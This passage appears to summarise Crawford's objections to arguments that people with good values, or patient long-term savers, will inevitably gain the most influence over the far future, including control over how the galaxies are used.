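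The result follows from the assumed rates, and Crawford concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever. But it is no more plausible that people with good values will always spread faster than every kind of fanatic. Fanatics may be more willing to seize power, while people with good values may be better at cooperating and forming accurate beliefs. Crawford concludes that we should not be confident about which group will have more influence.

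Crawford also denies that patient people must have more influence than impatient ones. Politicians who think only about the next election can still make decisions with effects that last for centuries. Someone who cares deeply about those centuries and knows how hard they are to predict may hesitate to act drastically. This objection is strongest if a few early decisions settle how people will use the galaxies, because a saver's advantage takes generations to build up.
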